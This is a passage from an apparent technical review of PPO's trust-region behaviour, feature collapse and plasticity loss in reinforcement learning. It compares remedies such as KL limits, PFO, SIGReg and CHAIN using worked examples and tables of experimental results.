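| $\alpha = \phi(y)/\phi(x)$ | Probability at $y$ | Ratio at $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
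| −1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| −2 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

The same problem occurs in the other direction when advantages are negative. If the first action is bad in both states and $\alpha = 2$, updates on $x$ stop when the action's probability there reaches 0.4, but they also lower its probability in $y$ to 0.31. The ratio in $y$ is then 0.62, below the lower limit of 0.8.

When the features have opposite signs, raising the action's probability in one state lowers it in the other, so two samples with positive advantages have opposing gradients. Take $\phi(x) = 1$ and $\phi(y) = -2$. If the advantages are equal, the update follows the gradient from $y$, which is larger because its feature is larger in magnitude. The probability at $y$ rises to 0.6, where the clip removes that gradient, and the probability at $x$ falls to about 0.45. Both ratios are within the limits, but an action with a positive advantage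 has become less likely at $x$.

If the advantage at $x$ is three times as large as at $y$, the probability at $x$ rises instead, reaching 0.6 and lowering the probability at $y$ to 0.31, well below the lower limit. This time the clip doesn't remove the gradient from $y$'s sample, since its ratio has moved in the wrong direction, but that gradient is too weak to prevent the fall. Once the probability at $x$ passes 0.6, the gradient from $x$ disappears and the one from $y$ brings the probability back under the limit, where the gradient from $x$ returns. The two probabilities therefore stay around 0.6 and 0.31.

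The feature can have opposite signs in two states only if its unit can output negative values, as tanh can. ReLU features are never negative, so when only one is live, two states can reinforce each other only if the same action is good in both. If an action is good in one state and bad in the other, the two samples push $d$ in opposite directions, and no value of $d$ fits both. The network can no longer prefer different actions in the two states, though the strength of its preference can still differ.

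The same reasoning extends to networks with many features. If the earlier layers stay fixed, a gradient step on state $x$ changes the output layer in proportion to the feature vector $\phi(x)$. The resulting change in the scores at $y$ is proportional to the inner product

$$\phi(x)^\top \phi(y).$$

If the two feature vectors are orthogonal, the step on $x$ has no effect on $y$, and a separate limit for each sample makes sense. As units die and the rank falls, the vectors line up and every update also affects other states. This is a concrete cause of the condition in Wang and colleagues' theorem. Moalla and colleagues had objected that nobody had shown why the gradients of different samples should align. The longer version of Wang and colleagues' paper counts how often these gradients align, but similar features explain why they would align most strongly near collapse.

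Because the example's features are frozen, it shows that collapsed features weaken the clip but cannot test whether a weak clip makes features collapse. Moalla and colleagues suggest that each problem worsens the other, but the evidence is mostly that the two occur close together in time. The example also cannot explain the first decline in rank, which starts while the features are still rich. Large ratios alone do not seem to start this decline, since some healthy agents also exceeded their clip limits.

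### A limit on KL divergence instead

TRPO would have stopped the update in the two-state example sooner, because it measures how much the policy changes in every state in the batch, whichever sample caused the change. When $x$ reaches 0.6 and $y$ reaches 0.69, the KL divergences are about 0.020 and 0.080. Their average is 0.050, five times the usual limit of 0.01. TRPO would have to stop with $x$ at about 0.54 and $y$ at about 0.59, when both ratios are still below 1.2.

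However, an average can hide a large change in a few states, and it leaves out states that are not in the batch. A KL limit also does not directly constrain the features, so Moalla and colleagues proposed PFO, which penalizes changes in the pre-activations. A KL penalty does not reliably protect PPO either. *Local Guidance, Global Impact* (2026) tried three fixed penalty strengths and one that decayed during training, and PPO still collapsed.

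### Less noise, less room to move

Gaussian policies have a second weakness, even when the network's features are healthy and every update stays within the KL limit. As the exploration noise $\sigma$ shrinks during training, the same limit lets the mean action move less. With a limit of $\delta$, the mean can move at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\delta}$ per update, or $0.14\sigma$ when $\delta = 0.01$.

| $\sigma$ | Largest change in the mean per update | Updates needed to move the mean by 1 |
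|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | about 7 |
| 0.3 | 0.042 | about 24 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | about 71 |
| 0.03 | 0.0042 | about 236 |

The limit covers all the action dimensions together. If an ant moves its eight joints equally, each can change by only $0.05\sigma$.

PPO's clip scales with the noise in the same way. For a single joint, if an action with a positive advantage lies one standard deviation from the old mean, its ratio reaches 1.2 once the mean has moved $0.20\sigma$ towards it. If the action lies two standard deviations away, the ratio reaches 1.2 after a move of only $0.09\sigma$.

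This slows adaptation, but how much depends on how consistent the gradients are. In Slippery Ant, the friction changes every 2 million steps, which is 1,000 updates with batches of 2,000 steps. At $\sigma = 0.1$, a KL limit of 0.01 would let the mean move by 14 in that time if every update pointed the same way, which is ample because the torques only range from −1 to 1. If the updates pointed in random directions, the mean would typically end up only about 0.45 from where it started. An agent with little noise also collects less varied data from which to estimate the gradients.

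Low noise also makes the limit easier to break. Grieco and colleagues showed that the gradient grows roughly as $1/\sigma$, while the permitted movement shrinks in proportion to $\sigma$. Adam's steps hardly depend on the scale of the gradient, so a step that was safe early in training can be far too large later, when $\sigma$ is smaller. This may explain some of the extreme ratios in the MuJoCo experiments. If an action is one standard deviation from the mean and the mean moves 6.5 standard deviations further away, the ratio falls to about $10^{-12}$. At $\sigma = 0.01$, that is a change of only 0.065 in the action. Moalla and colleagues let $\sigma$ depend on the network's features, so logging $\sigma$ over the same updates would help separate the effects of narrow policies from those of collapsed features.

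Discrete policies have a similar problem with unlikely actions. *BandPO* (2026) explains that a fixed clip range limits the change in an action's probability to a fixed fraction of its old value. With a range of 0.2, an action with probability 0.001 loses its gradient at 0.0012 and would need 35 successive updates to reach 0.5. An action with probability 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, so clipping never stops it from rising. A KL limit is less lopsided. If the other actions keep their relative probabilities, a KL limit of 0.01 lets the unlikely action rise from 0.001 to about 0.0135 in one update.

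The clip may itself help reduce exploration, because it lets likely actions gain more probability than unlikely ones. Wang and colleagues found that policies kept markedly higher entropy on all their robotics tasks when the clip was based on the KL divergence instead of the probability ratio. If the same happens over long training, the ratio clip could shrink the noise in the policy's actions and so tighten its own limit. A wider clip range gives the policy more room to change but protects less against large updates.

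### PPO under gradual changes

The discussion so far concerns what happens within an update. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) asked more broadly whether trust-region updates are enough to keep an agent performing well while its environment drifts. They changed the mass of four simulated bodies (a half-cheetah, a walker, a quadruped and a humanoid) every ten episodes. The mass followed a noisy sine wave, so it changed gradually and sometimes returned to earlier values. The agent received no signal of these changes.

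One study compared PPO with several agents built on TD3, an off-policy actor-critic algorithm. Its proposed method combines successor features with synaptic consolidation, a mechanism borrowed from neuroscience. Successor features predict which features of the environment the agent will encounter, and a separate set of weights turns those predictions into values. Synaptic consolidation links the trained weights to a chain of copies that change more and more slowly and pull the faster ones back towards older weights. As the masses changed, PPO ended with lower returns and a smaller area under the learning curve than the combined method, even though PPO used more environment samples.

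This is weak evidence that PPO lost plasticity. Chua and colleagues say they did not measure plasticity directly and judged adaptation from learning performance. PPO also discards each batch after use, while the TD3 agents reuse old experience, so PPO might well have trailed them even with a constant mass. Continual backpropagation, which is meant to restore plasticity, generally did no better than plain TD3 in these environments. Chua and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was instability, meaning new learning disrupted what the agent already knew.

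PPO can therefore fail in a drifting environment even if its network can still learn. To test whether that ability has declined, one could pause the drift late in training, start a new PPO agent at the current mass, and train both agents for the same number of steps. If the old agent ends up performing at least as well as the new one, its problem was keeping up with the drift.

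## Limiting how far the network's features move

Limiting how far the policy's outputs move does not protect the features behind them, and the limit works badly once those features have collapsed. Moalla and colleagues therefore proposed Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), which penalises changes in the policy network's pre-activations during an update. In two Atari games where PPO had collapsed, PFO kept the features richer and prevented the collapses. In later tests on simulated robots, where training was already stable, PFO raised feature rank but changed the reward only slightly.

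### How PFO works

PFO needs only small additions to PPO:

1. The agent collects a batch with its current policy and stores the pre-activations of the last hidden layer for every state.
2. For each minibatch, the program runs the same states through the updated network and computes the squared distance between the new pre-activations and the stored ones.
3. It multiplies the average distance by a coefficient, adds the result to PPO's loss and takes a gradient step.
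4. After the last epoch it discards the stored values, and the next batch supplies new ones.

If $z_\theta(s)$ is the vector of pre-activations for state $s$ and $z_{\text{old}}(s)$ is the stored vector, the penalty is

$$L^{\text{PFO}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\|z_\theta(s_t) - z_{\text{old}}(s_t)\|_2^2\right],$$

and the full loss is

$$-L^{\text{CLIP}} + c\,L^{\text{PFO}} - c_H H + c_V L^V,$$

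where $H$ is the policy's entropy, $L^V$ is the critic's error, and $c$, $c_H$ and $c_V$ are coefficients.

Moalla and colleagues also tried a version that covers every hidden layer. The basic version covers only the last one, which had 512 units in their Atari experiments. With batches of 1,024 steps, it stores only about half a million numbers. Covering the three convolutional layers as well raises the total to about 42 times that. Instead of storing these values, a program can keep a frozen copy of the old network and recompute them when needed.

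The penalty applies to pre-activations because a penalty on the features could not reactivate a ReLU unit whose output has dropped to zero. Suppose a unit's pre-activation in some state is 0.2 at the start of an update, and a few gradient steps push it to −3. Its output changes from 0.2 to 0, so a squared penalty on outputs would be only 0.04, and it would have no gradient because the unit's slope is now zero. The penalty on the pre-activation is $3.2^2 = 10.24$, and its gradient pushes the value back up. Saturated tanh units have a milder form of the same problem, since their slope is small but not zero.

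However, PFO cannot revive a unit that was already dead at the start of the update, because the stored value is negative and the penalty keeps the unit's value close to it.

Moalla and colleagues set the coefficient $c$ without tuning it, choosing the power of ten that made the penalty about as large as PPO's clipped objective typically was in runs without PFO. This gave 1 for Atari and for tanh networks on MuJoCo, and 10 for ReLU networks on MuJoCo. For the version that covers all layers on Atari, they used 10. This larger coefficient is odd if the penalty sums over units, as in the formula, because adding layers can only increase the sum and should call for a smaller coefficient. Their code may average over units instead, which is worth checking before reusing these values.

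Like clipping, PFO has no effect on the first gradient step, when the pre-activations still equal the stored ones. After that, it pulls the pre-activations back toward the stored ones in proportion to the distance between them, whereas clipping only removes a sample's gradient.

PFO also does not constrain the output layer's weights. In the two-state example, the earlier layers never changed, so PFO's penalty would have been zero throughout and the probability would have overshot the clip limit just as far. PFO can reduce such overshoots only by slowing the policy change that comes from the features, or by keeping the features of different states distinct over many updates.

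An older penalty, DR3, was designed for agents that learn values from a fixed dataset. It acts more directly on feature alignment by reducing the inner product between a state's features and those of the state that supplies its target. Moalla and colleagues did not build on DR3 because, they explain, it counteracts a side effect of temporal-difference learning that does not arise in on-policy training.

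### Results on the games that collapsed

Moalla and colleagues tested PFO on the tasks where collapse had been most pronounced. For each task and method, they pooled 15 runs, using five seeds for each of three settings of the number of epochs per batch, and averaged the measurements over the last 5% of training. Each seed produced the same initial network with and without PFO, so differences in initialization did not add noise to the comparison.

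They measured how far the policy exceeded its trust region by dividing the average of the ratios above the upper clip limit by the average of those below the lower limit. With their Atari clip range of 0.1, ratios just past the limits would give $1.1/0.9$, or about 1.2, while averages of 2 and 0.5 would give 4. A collapsed policy hardly changes, so its ratios stay within the limits and it would seem to respect its trust region. For collapsed runs, they therefore measured a period just before the collapse.

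On Phoenix and NameThisGame, PFO lowered the pre-activation norm, the number of dead units and the capacity loss, and it raised the feature rank. The excess ratio also fell, especially in the runs where it had been highest. No run with PFO collapsed on either game, and the best returns rose slightly. Two of the three epoch settings were meant to hasten collapse, so the pooled results come mostly from harsher training conditions than usual. But PFO also mitigated the collapse on Phoenix with the standard four epochs, when training continued to 200 million steps.

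The capacity test is the most direct evidence that PFO preserved plasticity. The researchers saved copies of the policy during training and trained each copy to reproduce the action probabilities of a randomly initialised network, on states the random network had visited. They restarted the optimiser for each test so that stale running averages could not affect the result. On Atari, the test made one pass over 36,000 steps of data, or about 140 gradient steps. It therefore measures how quickly a network can start learning something new, and a network that learned slowly but eventually succeeded would do badly.

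The median capacity loss was lower with PFO, but on Phoenix some of the highest values came from runs with PFO or another remedy. Moalla and colleagues explain this by the early collapse of some untreated runs. A collapsed network stops changing, so its capacity loss stops rising, while a network that hasn't collapsed keeps training and can eventually reach a higher capacity loss. Some networks therefore kept losing plasticity even though a remedy had prevented their performance from collapsing.

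### Sharing layers or resetting Adam instead

Many PPO programs let the actor and critic share every layer except their output layers, so both losses train the same features. Moalla and colleagues tried this as a remedy because the critic's loss might regularise the policy's features. It did so on Phoenix and NameThisGame, where rewards are frequent. The highest feature ranks fell, but the very low ranks of the collapsed runs disappeared, so most runs had a low but workable rank. Pre-activation norms and excess ratios also fell, and performance improved in some cases.

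Sharing layers between the policy and the critic was harmful in Gravitar, where rewards are rare. The critic's features collapse early in that game, and with shared layers the policy's features collapsed too. The feature rank collapsed completely, the probability ratios went far out of range, and the agent's performance collapsed.

To check whether rare rewards were responsible, the researchers hid each reward in Phoenix with a probability of 90%. Sharing layers, which had helped in the ordinary game, now made the agent worse. This is a good test because the game and the network stayed the same, but hiding rewards at random also makes them noisy. The same event earns a point only one time in ten, so rarity may not be the whole explanation. Moalla and colleagues add that the rule may not hold between different kinds of environment, such as an Atari game and a MuJoCo robot.

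"No Representation, No Trust" defines Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO) for an actor with its own network. In a shared network, the same penalty would also limit how much the critic's features can change, even though the critic's targets keep moving as the policy improves.

Their other two remedies changed the Adam optimiser. One cleared Adam's running averages after every batch, and the other lowered $\beta_2$, which controls the average of squared gradients, from 0.999 to 0.9. With four epochs, each Atari batch gives 16 gradient steps. The default average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, so it mixes gradients from more than 60 batches, each collected by a different policy. With $\beta_2 = 0.9$ it covers about ten steps, less than one batch. On MuJoCo a batch gives at least 320 steps, so the default average covers at most about three batches and there is less stale information to remove.

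On Atari, both changes lowered the pre-activation norm, raised the feature rank and reduced the excess ratio. They sometimes improved performance, but they did not prevent collapse, and they did poorly on Gravitar. Stale averages therefore seem to have contributed to the damage without being its main cause. Resets may also do harm. Adam corrects for the short history of its averages, so its first step after a reset moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate, even if the gradient is tiny. With a reset after every batch, that step always happens when PPO's clip has no effect.

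PFO improved the features and the ratios the most consistently of these remedies. Moalla and colleagues did not compare it with layer normalisation or weight decay, and their networks used neither. The comparison matters because Klein and colleagues conclude from their survey that general regularisation methods from supervised learning often outperform remedies designed specifically for plasticity. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 64 units in the MuJoCo policies, and every agent trained on a single unchanging task.

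### PFO on robots that were already stable

Tommaselli and colleagues tested PFO, with a coefficient of 1, on two larger networks. MLP-XXL is a plain network with five hidden layers, and SimBa-M has four residual blocks with layer normalisation. They trained three simulated robots to walk: the four-legged Spot and ANYmal-D, and the humanoid H1. The table gives averages over five seeds on flat ground. Rewards can be compared only between results for the same robot.

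| Robot | Network | Feature rank without PFO | Feature rank with PFO | Reward without PFO | Reward with PFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot | MLP-XXL | 48.6 | 51.0 | 316.7 | 300.9 |
| Spot | SimBa-M | 70.2 | 110.4 | 371.0 | 376.3 |
| ANYmal-D | MLP-XXL | 45.3 | 59.0 | 23.26 | 23.30 |
| ANYmal-D | SimBa-M | 66.9 | 123.0 | 24.12 | 24.31 |
| H1 | MLP-XXL | 33.7 | 47.0 | 32.22 | 33.08 |
| H1 | SimBa-M | 66.7 | 91.7 | 35.33 | 34.27 |

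Feature rank rose in all six comparisons, by between 5% and 84%. Reward rose in four and fell in two, and no change was larger than 5%. With five seeds per setting, reward changes this small could easily be noise. Tommaselli and colleagues also tried PFO on rough ground and in the environment they used to prepare policies for a real Spot robot, but with only one or two runs per network.

These robots trained stably without PFO, so it had no collapse to prevent. The results are therefore better evidence about the drawbacks of using PFO as a precaution, which were small, than about its benefits. The runs with ten epochs per batch instead of five would have matched the Atari tests more closely, but Tommaselli and colleagues did not include PFO in those.

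Another change to the network shows even more clearly that a higher rank need not help. Tommaselli and colleagues replaced each square weight matrix in MLP-XXL with a product of two or four matrices. The network can still represent the same functions, but gradient descent updates the weights differently. On Spot, both rank and reward rose. On H1, the rank rose from 34 to about 63, but the reward fell by 18% with two matrices and by a third with four. The factored networks also used lower learning rates, which may explain part of the fall.

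A very low rank does seem to hurt performance. Removing the residual connections from SimBa-M on Spot cut its feature rank from 79 to 6 and its reward from 361 to 256, in a single run of each version. On Atari, the ratios went far out of range only when the rank was below about ten. This suggests that, in the PFO results, raising the rank helps when a network would otherwise fall to a handful of directions, but matters little when it already has 70.

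### Small movements add up

Like PPO's clip, PFO measures change from the start of the current update, so it limits how far the features move in each update but not how far they move over many updates. The consequences below follow from the formula, not from experiments.

Suppose training moves the pre-activations a total distance $D$ in a straight line. If this happens in one update, the penalty reaches $cD^2$ by the end. If it happens in $n$ equal steps, one per update, the penalties reached in each update add up to

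$$n \cdot c\left(\frac{D}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{cD^2}{n}.$$

When the same movement is spread over 1,000 updates, the total penalty is therefore a thousandth as large. If the pre-activation norm grows by only 0.1% per batch, it is 2.7 times as large after 1,000 batches. An Atari run of 100 million frames has about 32,500 batches, so even growth of 0.01% per batch would multiply the norm by 26. Movements in random directions would largely cancel, but steady growth like that Moalla and colleagues saw in PPO would not.

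PFO did keep the norm lower in experiments, so the penalty must have slowed this growth considerably, but it may not slow it enough for training that never ends. One can check by saving some states early in training and logging the norm of their pre-activations as training continues. If the logarithm of the norm keeps rising linearly, the norm is growing exponentially and PFO is only delaying the problem.

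The moving reference also has an advantage when the task changes. The features may then need to change a great deal, and PFO allows this as long as it happens gradually. In Slippery Ant, for example, PPO makes about 1,000 updates between changes of friction, so the features can move far with little penalty.

A fixed reference would stop the slow drift, but it can also hold back new learning. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (Si and Qin, 2026) tested this in supervised learning. Si and Qin trained image networks on a sequence of 20 five-class ImageNet tasks, mixing some images from earlier tasks with the new ones. After the first task, they recorded each network's activations on a fixed set of images from that task. In some networks, they then penalised any later departure from those activations in two of the four stages.

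Without the penalty, the activations drifted steadily, but accuracy on the first task stayed high. A stronger penalty reduced the drift and left accuracy on the first task intact, but it lowered accuracy on new tasks. Si and Qin trained ten networks for each setting, always with the tasks in the same order. They note that the penalty may hinder learning for reasons unrelated to drift, and that a better-designed penalty might reduce accuracy on new tasks less.

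The study also tested using a KL divergence to limit changes in the network's outputs for earlier classes. The activations still drifted, though more slowly than with stored images alone. A trust region on a policy likewise slows feature drift without stopping it.

A network that learns poorly under such a penalty may still have its plasticity and be able to learn as soon as the penalty is removed. The same applies to PFO, so a fair test would remove the penalty from a saved copy of the agent and compare how well that copy and a fresh network learn. If the copy learns just as well, the penalty was too strong but did no lasting damage.

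### Shaping the features instead of holding them still

In *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) push the distribution of the features towards a fixed shape rather than limiting how much the features change. The shape is a Gaussian centred on zero that is equally wide in every direction ("isotropic").

Their argument concerns a critic whose output is a weighted sum of its features. Let $w$ be the output weights, $w^*$ the best weights for the current targets, and $e = w - w^*$ the gap between them. If the matrix $\Sigma$ of average products between features stays fixed, then under gradient descent with very small steps the gap changes at the rate

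$$\dot e = -2\Sigma e - \dot w^*.$$

The first term shrinks the gap between the actual weights and the best weights, and the second widens it as the targets move. If the best weights move at a steady speed $v$ in a direction where $\Sigma$ has eigenvalue $\lambda$, the actual weights end up trailing them by $v/(2\lambda)$.

If two features share a total variance of 2 equally, both eigenvalues are 1 and the weights lag by $0.5v$ in every direction. If the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, the weights lag by only $0.26v$ in the first direction but by $5v$ in the second. Spreading the variance evenly minimizes the largest possible lag, so it is the best choice when the direction in which the targets will move is unknown. If the targets only ever moved in the first direction, the uneven features would be better.

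A Gaussian is used rather than another isotropic distribution because extreme values are rare in it. Saheb Pasand and colleagues argue that features with heavier tails would occasionally destabilize the weights.

The method applies this idea with a penalty called SIGReg, which other researchers developed for learning from unlabelled data. At each step, the program draws 16 random directions $v_k$ and projects every feature vector $\phi$ in the batch onto them, giving numbers $z = v_k^\top \phi$. For each direction, it compares the average of $e^{iuz}$ over the batch with $e^{-\sigma^2u^2/2}$, the value for a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, at eight frequencies $u$ up to 5. The penalty grows with the difference. Because the directions change at every step, the full distribution of features gradually comes to resemble a Gaussian.

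SIGReg and PFO penalise different changes. If two units swapped roles, the features would carry the same information as before, but PFO would penalise the swap. SIGReg would not, on average, because the cloud of features would keep its shape. If all the features slowly doubled in size, PFO would penalise each small step but not the accumulated growth, whereas SIGReg's penalty would remain until the features shrank again. However, SIGReg doesn't limit how far the features of a particular state can move in one update.

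The clearest evidence that SIGReg preserves plasticity comes from supervised learning. Saheb Pasand and colleagues trained networks on small photographs and periodically shuffled the labels. With the Adam optimiser, SIGReg raised average training accuracy from 33% to 50% and cut the share of dormant units from 18.5% to 0.4%.

The evidence for PPO is weaker. SIGReg improved learning curves in 39 of 57 Atari games, with an average gain of 25.5% over all 57. But the researchers tried two penalty strengths and kept whichever did better on each game, while the baseline had only one version. If all three versions differed only by luck, the better of the two penalised ones would still beat the baseline in two thirds of the games, or 38 of 57, so the count of 39 is no evidence of a benefit. The average gain may be real, but it was only 7.9% on a subset of ten games, and choosing the better strength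 inflates both averages.

SIGReg helped Parallelized Q-Networks (PQN), a relative of DQN that learns from many copies of the environment at once, much more than it helped PPO. It improved PQN's scores on 51 of the 57 games, with a median gain of 138%. Saheb Pasand and colleagues suggest that PPO had less to gain because its features were already closer to the target shape and its scores were higher. PPO with SIGReg also learned faster and more steadily on four simulated control tasks, over five runs each.

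Like shared layers, SIGReg did poorly in games with rare rewards. In Freeway, it raised the feature rank and reduced dormancy but made both PPO and PQN worse, and PQN collapsed completely. PQN also got worse in Pitfall and Private Eye, where rewards are rare, and in the visually simple games Bowling and Robotank. Saheb Pasand and colleagues suspect that the penalty's constant signal interferes with learning when rewards carry little information, but they have not established this. They also leave continual reinforcement learning to future work, so the shuffled labels were their only test of a changing task.

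## Limiting side effects on states outside the batch

PPO's clip and PFO both measure change on the states in the current minibatch, but an update also changes the network's outputs in other states. Researchers call these side effects churn, and the CHAIN method penalises them directly. CHAIN has improved PPO in many tests with changing tasks, but the evidence that it does so by preserving plasticity is weaker.

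### Churn in values and in policies

Suppose an update changes a critic's weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ and a policy's weights from $\phi$ to $\phi'$. For a state $\bar s$ and action $\bar a$ outside the training batch, Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, define value churn and policy churn as

$$c_Q = Q_{\theta'}(\bar s, \bar a) - Q_\theta(\bar s, \bar a), \qquad c_\pi = \pi_{\phi'}(\bar s) - \pi_\phi(\bar s).$$

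The definition of policy churn applies to a policy that outputs a single action. For a policy that outputs action probabilities, the KL divergence can replace the difference.

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that estimate the value of each action and mostly take the one with the highest estimate. In Atari games, a single gradient step changed which action had the highest estimate in about 9% of states for Double DQN, a variant of DQN. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a 10% change would take, the median answer was 1,000. Fixing the data distribution or the targets barely reduced the churn, but replacing the deep network with a linear one reduced it greatly. They conclude that churn comes from noisy updates to a network in which every update can affect every state.

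In reinforcement learning, these side effects feed back into training. Value churn changes the critic's future targets and which actions look best. Policy churn changes the data the agent collects. Both alter the next update, which causes more churn. Tang and Berseth call this the chain effect. They derive the bias that churn adds to the next update, but leave for future work a theory of how that bias builds up over many updates.

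Churn can also push PPO outside its trust region. Suppose an action's probability ratio is 1.15 after an update on its own minibatch, and the update on the next minibatch raises the action's probability by another 10% as a side effect. The ratio becomes 1.265, above the usual limit of 1.2. The clip has no effect on this change because the sample was not in the minibatch that caused it.

### Why similar gradients spread an update

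How far an update spreads depends on the neural tangent kernel. For a network with output $f_\theta(x)$, this is the matrix of inner products between the output's gradients at different inputs:

$$N(x, y) = \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)^\top \nabla_\theta f_\theta(y).$$

It is the matrix $G$ from Prakash and colleagues' theory. After a small step of plain gradient descent on input $x$, with loss $L$ and learning rate $\eta$, the output at another input $\bar x$ changes by about

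$$-\eta\, N(\bar x, x)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_\theta(x)}.$$

If the two gradients are orthogonal, the step has almost no effect at $\bar x$. The spillover in the two-state example is a special case where only the output layer learns.

The gradient alignment that causes churn also affects plasticity, because it makes it harder to learn different outputs for $x$ and $\bar x$. Suppose the gradients at the two inputs have length 1 and inner product $c$. A step that raises the output at $x$ by 0.1 then raises the output at $\bar x$ by $0.1c$. If a new task requires the output to rise at $x$ and fall by the same amount at $\bar x$, the kernel's eigenvalue for this change is $1-c$, so each step on both inputs multiplies the error by $1-\eta(1-c)$. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$, halving the error takes about 7 steps if $c = 0$ and 69 if $c = 0.9$.

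Alignment helps if both outputs need to rise. The eigenvalue is then $1+c$, and with $c = 0.9$ the error halves in about 3 steps. Shared gradients can be useful generalisation or harmful interference, depending on the task.

A network can also lose plasticity without high churn, because churn depends on the size of the gradients as well as their alignment. The gradients had almost vanished in the Atari agents that Abbas and colleagues examined, so churn should have been low.

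### How CHAIN works

CHAIN, short for Churn Approximated Reduction, adds four steps to ordinary training:

1. Draw a training batch and a separate reference batch from the agent's experience.
2. Run the reference batch through the current network and through a copy from one update earlier.
3. Compute the average difference between their outputs, multiply it by a coefficient and add it to the training loss.
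4. Take a gradient step and keep the weights from before the step as the new earlier copy.

Write $Q$ and $\pi$ for the current networks, $Q^-$ and $\pi^-$ for the copies from one update earlier, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{ref}}$ for an average over the reference batch. The value and policy penalties are

$$L_{QC} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{ref}}\left[(Q - Q^-)^2\right], \qquad L_{PC} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{ref}}\left[d(\pi, \pi^-)\right].$$

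The distance $d$ is the squared difference for a deterministic policy and the KL divergence for a stochastic one. The critic minimises its usual loss plus $\lambda_Q L_{QC}$, and the actor maximises its usual objective minus $\lambda_\pi L_{PC}$. With PPO, Tang and Berseth penalise only policy churn.

CHAIN's penalty reverses part of the change caused by the previous update. Ideally, it would limit the change caused by the coming update, but that change is unknown until the update is over. Reversing the previous change can also undo intended learning, because the reference batch excludes the current training batch but may include states from the previous one. With minibatches of 125 from a rollout of 1,000 steps, random sampling would take about one in seven reference states from the previous minibatch.

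The coefficient is hard to set by hand. For PPO on simulated robots, Tang and Berseth used 5,000 for the ant and 50 for the others. They therefore also offer an automatic rule,

$$\lambda_\pi = \beta\, \frac{|\bar L_\pi|}{|\bar L_{PC}|},$$

where the bars denote running averages of PPO's policy loss and the penalty. The target ratio $\beta$ still needed different values in different sets of tasks.

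CHAIN reduced PPO's policy churn on four simulated robots with a fixed task. Returns improved on two and were similar on the other two. CHAIN also helped larger networks. When the network's layers were four times as wide, the ant's average return over six seeds after 10 million steps was 4,917 with CHAIN and 3,014 without it.

A lower learning rate also reduces churn, so Tang and Berseth tested whether it could replace CHAIN. Halving the learning rate of TD3 cut its return on a walking robot from 4,059 to 2,775, but halving that of Double DQN improved its score in both games they tried, from 15.1 to 19.3 and from 49.2 to 55.8. A lower learning rate is therefore a poor substitute for CHAIN in TD3, but it might account for some of CHAIN's benefit in Double DQN.

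### The claimed cycle between kernel rank and churn

*Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to changing tasks and calls it C-CHAIN. The paper also proposes that churn and a falling kernel rank worsen each other.

Let $\mathcal{E}_i$ be the vector of a network's errors on task $i$, with one entry per input. Let $S_i$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each input in the training batch and a 0 for every other input. One gradient step changes the errors to approximately

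$$\mathcal{E}_i(\theta_{t+1}) \approx (I - \eta N S_i)\, \mathcal{E}_i(\theta_t).$$

Through $N$, errors in the training batch also change the outputs on inputs outside it. The proposed cycle has three stages:

1. The network fits simple targets from a limited set of data. Gradient descent favours simple functions that respond alike to many inputs, so gradients align and the kernel loses rank.
2. With aligned gradients, each update causes more churn.
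3. When the task changes, earlier churn has already shaped the network's outputs on the new data, and the kernel has a lower rank than at initialisation. Training on the new task then continues the decline.

The equation supports only the second stage of the cycle, because it describes how the kernel changes the errors but not how training changes the kernel. The rest of the cycle is a verbal argument. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, small steps, squared error and a fixed target function within each task. PPO instead trains its actor with Adam and a clipped objective that changes with every batch. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers still dispute whether churn is a cause or a symptom of plasticity loss.

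CHAIN's penalty also differs from the theory behind it. Tang and colleagues differentiate their formula for churn and obtain two terms. One pushes the kernel entries between training and reference inputs towards zero, and the other rescales the ordinary gradient. The first term contains second derivatives of the network, but the gradient of CHAIN's penalty contains only first derivatives, because the penalty compares the current outputs with those of a fixed earlier copy. If the penalty makes gradients less alike, it must do so indirectly. Tang and colleagues suggest estimating the second derivatives as a more direct approach for future work.

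### Results on changing tasks

Tang and colleagues tested C-CHAIN on 24 sequences of tasks. They scored each method by its average return over all of training, so both faster learning and better final policies raise the score. They compared C-CHAIN with plain PPO, with PPO reset to new weights at every task change, and with other remedies whose settings they tuned.

Four of the sequences used small control problems. Each new task added a different fixed random offset to the agent's observations. Each sequence had ten tasks, except MountainCar's, which had five. The table gives averages over six seeds, and higher is better.

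| Environment | Plain PPO | PPO with resets | TRAC | Weight clipping | L2 Init | C-CHAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −373 | −126 | −167 | −119 | −134 | −119 |
| CartPole | 62 | 300 | 217 | 154 | 266 | 160 |
| LunarLander | −499 | 1 | −58 | −59 | −7 | −17 |
| MountainCar | −347 | −323 | −400 | −268 | −369 | −246 |

TRAC is an optimiser that pulls weights back towards their initial values, weight clipping caps their size, and L2 Init penalises their distance from initialisation. C-CHAIN had the best total among the remedies, at −221 compared with −244 for L2 Init. That lead depends entirely on MountainCar, without which L2 Init's total would be 125 and C-CHAIN's 24. In CartPole, C-CHAIN scored just over half as much as PPO with resets.

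The results were much stronger on ProcGen, a set of 16 video games with generated levels. Agents trained on five levels of each game in turn, for 2 million steps per level. C-CHAIN had the best average over six seeds in 14 of the 16 games. Its scores across all the games totalled 101.8, compared with 77.3 for TRAC, 75.2 for layer normalisation, 70.8 for PPO with resets and 55.0 for plain PPO.

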